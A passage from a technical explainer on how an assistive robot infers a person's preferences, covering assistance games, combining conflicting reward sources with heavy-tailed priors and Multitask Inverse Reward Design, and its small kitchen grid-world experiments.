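In Lazarski and Fisac's solution, the robot assumes the person chose the move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, this reasoning identifies the goal in one move whatever the robot believed before. The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person. Milli's comparison suggests that a robot that treats ordinary behaviour as a signal can go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach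 it.

The result shows a risk for robots that take their starting belief from the state of a room. If a vase is still intact after ten trips, the robot is 97% sure that Alice is careful. If she is actually indifferent and does something that an indifferent person is twice as likely to do as a careful person, the robot's probability that she is indifferent rises only from 3% to about 6%. When the state gives stronger evidence for a mistaken inference, Alice's behavior has to be clearer to correct it.

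*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated games of this kind. In each round, the person acts on a preference that may differ from the last round's, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. After T rounds, the total shortfall from this 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the two agents agree on a code beforehand. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which Alice's robot cannot do.

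None of these three studies used the initial state as evidence of what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues drew the goal from a collection of houses and trained the assistant to infer it from the player's moves. Lazarski and Fisac define the starting belief as a probability given s₀, but in their example they set it by hand to a range of values. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model has no physical state that carries over from one round to the next. A natural first test would be to have an assistant join a player who is halfway through building a house, since the blocks already in place would show part of the plan before the player made another move.

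## Combining the rewards when one of them may be wrong

Waiting and asking can correct a robot's beliefs only if the robot still considers the truth possible. A robot that multiplies the likelihoods of two sources may have ruled out the truth, because a false assumption about either source can make it almost certain of something that neither source supports.

In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, while a method that learns from choices confidently infers that she prefers cake. At least one of the methods rests on a poor assumption. Alice may ask for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but have moments of weakness.

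### How multiplication produces false confidence

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice has asked for toast four times and has eaten cake four times when she could have had either. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: toast is worth 5 more to her than cake, cake is worth 5 more than toast, or she likes both equally. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks the food they value more 99.3% of the time if the two differ by 5.

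| Hypothesis | Probability of four requests for toast | Probability of eating cake four times | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers toast | 0.97 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| Likes both equally | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| Prefers cake | 0.000000002 | 0.97 | 0.000000002 |

Every hypothesis makes at least one half of this record improbable. The products add up to only 0.004, compared with 0.95 if Alice had asked for toast four times and eaten it four times. Normalising divides each product by their sum, which removes this sign that the sources conflict. The robot then believes, at odds of about a million to 1, that Alice likes both foods equally. If the sources had agreed, it would have been less certain, with a probability of 99.6% that she prefers toast. If she does prefer toast but gives in to temptation, the robot is wrong and sees no reason to ask.

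In the vase example, conflicting evidence left the robot with a probability of 0.52 because it considered only two hypotheses and none in between.

Gaussian distributions cause the same problem. If one source puts a weight at 0 and the other puts it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the product is centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both sources' values are about seven of these smaller standard deviations from the centre. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of work on this problem in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They recommend distributions with heavy tails, which treat large errors as unlikely but not practically impossible. With such distributions, as the conflict grows, the posterior typically moves towards one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence.

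The choice of tails then determines whether the robot is bold or conservative. If only the state-inferred reward has heavy tails, the robot discards it when the two sources conflict severely and follows the designer. If both sources have the same heavy tails, both rewards can remain plausible in the posterior. With Cauchy distributions, a standard heavy-tailed choice, the posterior density in the example is nearly seven times as high near 0 and near 10 as at 5. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the formal results cover much simpler models than those in routine use.

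One can also look for the warning that normalising removes. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, study a method that simulates data under many parameter values and keeps the values whose simulations resemble the real data. Two versions of the method gave very different answers in a simple test with a wrong assumption about the variance, but they agree when the assumption is right. The researchers propose checking how often the simulations match the data and whether the two versions agree.

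### Correcting the model of Alice or doubting it

The conflict over cake would disappear if the robot had the right model of Alice. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and their susceptibility to temptation. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. A small nearby pleasure can then outweigh a better, more distant one, even if the person preferred the better one when both were distant. In one example, someone ate at a doughnut shop on two occasions and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, but the full model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café.

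This approach requires the robot's designer to anticipate the right bias, and several explanations usually fit the same few choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also finds that even a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers both θ and β, where β reflects how well its model can explain the person's behaviour. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm towards the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. No θ explains the push well, so the robot infers a low β and learns little from the push.

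The same idea helps with the toast and cake if the robot infers a separate β for each source. Suppose each β is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means that the source is pure noise. The posterior is then about 45% for toast, 45% for cake and 11% for no preference, which is a sensible summary of the evidence. Allowing for one source being worthless has moved the robot from near certainty to real doubt.

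Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with many hypotheses can often explain a single input fairly well and mistake a missing feature for noise. It may need many varied inputs before it finds that no hypothesis explains them all. The state of a room is only one observation, so the robot can seldom tell from it that its model of Alice is wrong.

### Four requirements for a broader distribution

Krasheninnikov and colleagues take the two rewards as given and do not try to decide which is wrong. They want the robot to retreat to a broader distribution over rewards that is still informative enough to act on. They base their requirements for this distribution on its two intended uses, preserving option value and choosing questions.

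The distribution should include all feature-by-feature mixtures of the two rewards. If each weight in each reward has a small, independent chance of being wrong, then where the two rewards give a feature different weights, one of those weights is probably right. The right weight may come from the first reward for some features and from the second for others. In Alice's room, the true reward is a mixture that matches neither input, because it combines the designer's weight for the purple door with the penalty for broken vases inferred from the state.

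It should also include intermediate tradeoffs. In the flight-booking example, an hour of Alice's time is worth 9 dollars according to one source and about 11 cents according to the other. The best flight depends on what an hour is actually worth to her, as follows.

| Value of an hour | Best flight |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 dollars | 1 dollar, 9 hours |
| 0.25 to 1.33 dollars | 2 dollars, 5 hours |
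| 1.33 to 3 dollars | 6 dollars, 2 hours |
| Above 3 dollars | 9 dollars, 1 hour |

Feature-by-feature mixtures add only one new value, 1 dollar per hour, because the two sources use the same two numbers in opposite order. With these mixtures, an assistant would consider the five-hour flight but never the two-hour one. A distribution over all the values in between would lead it to consider both flights.

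When the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should be informative about that behaviour. If both lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use soap. Under the strong version of this requirement, if the two rewards lead to the same count for one feature, every reward in the distribution must lead to that count too. The medium version applies only when the two rewards lead to the same counts for all features. The weak version applies only when every feature-by-feature mixture of the two rewards also leads to those counts.

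Finally, the distribution should be balanced, with about equal probability on the behaviours that each of the two inputs favours. This matters because the option-value rule gives little protection to a behaviour that few of the possible rewards favour.

These requirements partly conflict. A distribution that relies on agreement between the inputs will mislead the robot if both are wrong in the same way, but one that allows for such errors gives it less guidance.

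### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. Like inverse reward design, it assumes only that each input reward produces good behaviour for some task in the environment at hand. It draws one reward from the distribution in three steps:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories with a noisily rational planner, using the first reward with probability b for each trajectory and the second reward otherwise.
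3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives a sample of rewards. In the experiments, b came from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which favours uneven shares. About 41% of draws are more uneven than 9 to 1.

The first theorem about MIRD concerns the behaviour that its rewards produce. Let F₁ and F₂ be the expected feature counts under the two inputs, and F_fit the expected feature counts under a fitted reward. Then

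F_fit = b F₁ + (1 − b) F₂

The proof starts from the average feature counts of the simulated trajectories, which are b F₁ + (1 − b) F₂ because a share b of the trajectories comes from the first reward. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until the expected counts match these averages, the same condition that made the gradient zero in RLSP. The fitted reward therefore reproduces the mixture's feature counts, apart from sampling error and the effect of any prior on the weights.

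MIRD meets the strong requirement on informativeness because, if both inputs produce the same count for a feature, any mixture of the two also produces that count.

The second theorem limits how badly the robot can do. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the true weights gives

true return = b × (true return of the first input) + (1 − b) × (true return of the second input)

An average of two numbers cannot be lower than the smaller one, so the worst true return from any reward in the distribution equals the true return from following the worse input. Adding the rewards does not guarantee this, since the sum can lead to an outcome that neither input would produce on its own, as in the example with three outcomes. But the same equation also means that a robot following one of MIRD's rewards cannot do better on average than it would by following the better input.

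MIRD leaves out most feature-by-feature mixtures and, when the inputs conflict on more than one feature, some intermediate tradeoffs. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", includes them. It simulates trajectories from all the feature-by-feature mixtures, in randomly drawn proportions, and fits one reward to those trajectories. MIRD's guarantee about the worse input doesn't hold for MIRD-IF, because a mixture can lead to worse behaviour than either input.

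Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two variants with five simpler methods.

| Method | Rewards in the distribution | Includes all mixtures | Includes intermediate tradeoffs | Informative where inputs agree | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | One weighted sum | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | A bell curve around the average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Averages of the inputs | Random weighted averages of the two rewards | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
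| Averages of the mixtures | Random weighted averages of all the mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Each mixture with equal probability | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | Rewards fitted to behaviour from the two inputs | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Rewards fitted to behaviour from all the mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

No method meets every requirement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for most uses and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution include the true reward. If the robot only needs to preserve option value, they also consider uniform points a good choice.

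### The cooking experiments

The experiments used a small grid-world kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. In each experiment the robot planned with the option-value rule, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

In one experiment, the first reward gave 3 for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Four combinations of the weights for cake and toast are possible, and pasta is the best food only in the one where both weights are zero. With the Gaussian method, averages of the mixtures, uniform points or MIRD-IF, the robot left the flour untouched so that it could still make pasta. With MIRD or averages of the inputs, it made dough and stopped. With addition, it went on to make cake or toast.

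Krasheninnikov and colleagues count this same experiment as a success for opposite groups of methods, depending on the requirement. Keeping the flour is right if the features may be wrong independently, while making dough is right if the robot should trust what the inputs agree on, because neither input alone would lead it to make pasta. The experiment shows that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but not which would serve Alice better.

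A second experiment combined the designer's reward with one inferred from the state. The kitchen already contained a cake, presumably because someone had baked it, and RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cakes and nearly zero for everything else. The designer's reward gave 1 for cake. Both rewards favoured baking another cake, and the robot baked one with all seven methods except the Gaussian.

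The Gaussian method's fixed spread leaves a probability of about 22% that Alice dislikes cake, even though the average weight for cake is 0.55. In a simplified calculation, that is enough to stop the robot from baking. Waiting one step gives up an average reward of 0.55, but baking now risks an average loss of 0.088 for every remaining step, because a cake cannot be unbaked. With seven or more steps left, the average loss from baking is larger than the reward given up by waiting, so the robot keeps waiting.

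The failure depends on the assumed noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.33 instead of 1, the probability that Alice dislikes cake would fall below 1%. A standard deviation of 1 may suit a designer's weight of 1, but it is ten times the weight that RLSP inferred. This is the same problem of units, but here it made the robot too conservative.

This was the only experiment in the paper that used a reward inferred from a state, and the two sources agreed. The paper therefore doesn't test the case where Alice's robot needs the method, when the designer asks for a change and the state is evidence against it.

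The last experiment tested balance with the unequal rewards for toast and cake described earlier, where addition always led to toast. The researchers also varied how strongly the planner protected its options. The larger reward for toast overwhelmed the smaller one for cake least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, and the robot usually made dough and stopped. MIRD did somewhat better than MIRD-IF. Of the four mixtures of the weights for cake and toast, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither, so mixing features shifts the distribution towards toast.

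Sometimes both variants left the robot doing nothing. If all the simulated trajectories in a set happen to end in toast, the fitted reward may give negative weights to cake and dough, although neither input reward does. The robot then avoids making dough.

### Both variants in Alice's room

The following calculation applies the two variants to the running example and is not from the paper. It treats the three plans as a single choice and assumes an almost perfect planner. With the features in the order purple door, broken vase, black door, the inputs are the designer's reward, (1, 0, 0), and the state-inferred reward, (0, −0.4, 0.05).

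The designer's reward leads the robot through the vase, and the state-inferred reward leads it to stay at the black door. Every reward in MIRD's distribution therefore produces some mixture of these two plans. If b is the share of the mixture that goes through the vase, the average true return is 3.4b, or 1.7 when both inputs have equal influence. Going around the vase would earn 5, but MIRD excludes that plan because neither input reward leads to it.

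The fitted weights can also reward damage. Suppose a fitted reward has to make the robot stay about half the time and break the vase about half the time, with only a 1% chance of going round. Going round must then earn less reward than either of the other plans. The smallest weights that produce these probabilities are about (−0.08, 0.45, 0.35), which reward the robot for every step with a broken vase. This does no more harm in Alice's room than the theorem allows, but in another room a robot with the same reward might go looking for vases to break. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out more generally that a reward for use in a new environment has to be close to the true one, not merely produce the same behaviour in the old environment.

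MIRD-IF starts from eight mixtures. Two lead the robot through the vase, two lead it around the vase and two leave it at the black door. The other two have ties. If the planner breaks ties evenly, the robot goes around the vase 35% of the time, stays at the black door 35% of the time and takes the short way through the vase 29% of the time. The average true return rises from 1.7 to about 2.8. One of the eight mixtures, (1, −0.4, 0), is the true reward, so a question about the vase could lead the robot to it.

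MIRD has the advantage here that its mixtures of behaviour stay the same if the designer gives 100 points for each step at the purple door instead of 1, because both inputs still lead to the same plans. MIRD-IF combines the inflated weight with the vase penalty from the state, and with weights of 100 and −0.4 the robot breaks the vase. The share of the way round drops to 10%, all of it from ties. The untied mixtures include the way round only if the designer's weight is below 1.8, the same as the upper threshold for λ when the robot added the two rewards.

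Excluding the way round is sometimes right. When the room has a second vase in the corner, going round breaks that vase, while staying and taking the short way both leave it whole. The inputs agree on this feature, so the robot keeps the second vase intact under every reward in MIRD's distribution, but would break it under some of MIRD-IF's.

A broad distribution is also of little use to a robot that plans only with the average reward. The average of the eight mixtures is (0.5, −0.2, 0.025), which is half the sum of the two inputs, so a robot that maximised it would act exactly as if the inputs had been added with λ = 1.

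### Cost and later tests

MIRD needs a lot of computation. To draw a single reward, it plans with both inputs and then solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, which requires planning again at every step of the fit. Drawing 100 rewards takes 100 fits. For MIRD-IF, the number of mixtures also doubles with every feature on which the inputs differ, so 20 such features give over a million mixtures.

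The kitchen was small enough for the program to list every state, and the robot knew what each action would do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a deep-learning method could do the fitting in larger environments, but running it once per sample might take too much computation. They suggest possibly using a Bayesian neural network instead, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. They add that MIRD could take a policy, such as one that imitates a person, as an input in place of a reward.

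*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the work on conflicting rewards and compares the problem to disagreement between people judging the same behaviour. It also describes systems that use each source for a different purpose, such as one for the objective and another for safety constraints, so that the sources don't have to be combined. In Alice's room, this would mean taking the task from the designer's reward and the prohibitions from the state of the room.

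The paper left one use untested, which is choosing questions. Merker and colleagues did the nearest later work on this, but their method starts from demonstrations rather than from two conflicting rewards.

Later experiments suggest that multiplying likelihoods can still work when some assumptions are wrong. Baur and colleagues gave their method, MAVRL, four types of feedback and made one of them noisier or less well calibrated than the model assumed. When the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or emergency stops, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its score in two grid worlds. When it learned from the faulty type alone, its score fell to between 22% and 79% of its earlier value. Faulty demonstrations did more damage, as the earlier drop from 100 to 38 showed. Corrupting all four types was about as harmful as corrupting the demonstrations alone.

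This is only partly reassuring for Alice's robot, because it has two sources instead of four, and the faults in these tests were mostly extra noise rather than systematic bias. Adding sources also doesn't always help. If a friend of Alice's also reported four times that she prefers toast, and the robot treated these reports like her own requests, the odds that she likes both foods equally would still be over 100,000 to 1.

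Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove how far additional sources can help. In their setting, M sources compare the robot's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy in each of K episodes. The number ω limits how far each source's preference probabilities can depart from the ideal ones, added up over all episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's total shortfall is at most

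√(K/M) + ω

and no algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller one. If the robot instead pools all the answers as if they were unbiased, the shortfall can reach ω√K. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 20, these formulas give 70 and 2,000. With 100 sources, the first figure falls to 30, but it can never fall below 20.

The guarantee is useful only if the total error ω stays small compared with the number of episodes. If a source's constant bias towards the status quo shifted the preference probabilities by 0.1 in every episode, ω would reach 1,000 after 10,000 episodes. Adding more sources with the same bias would not reduce this error.
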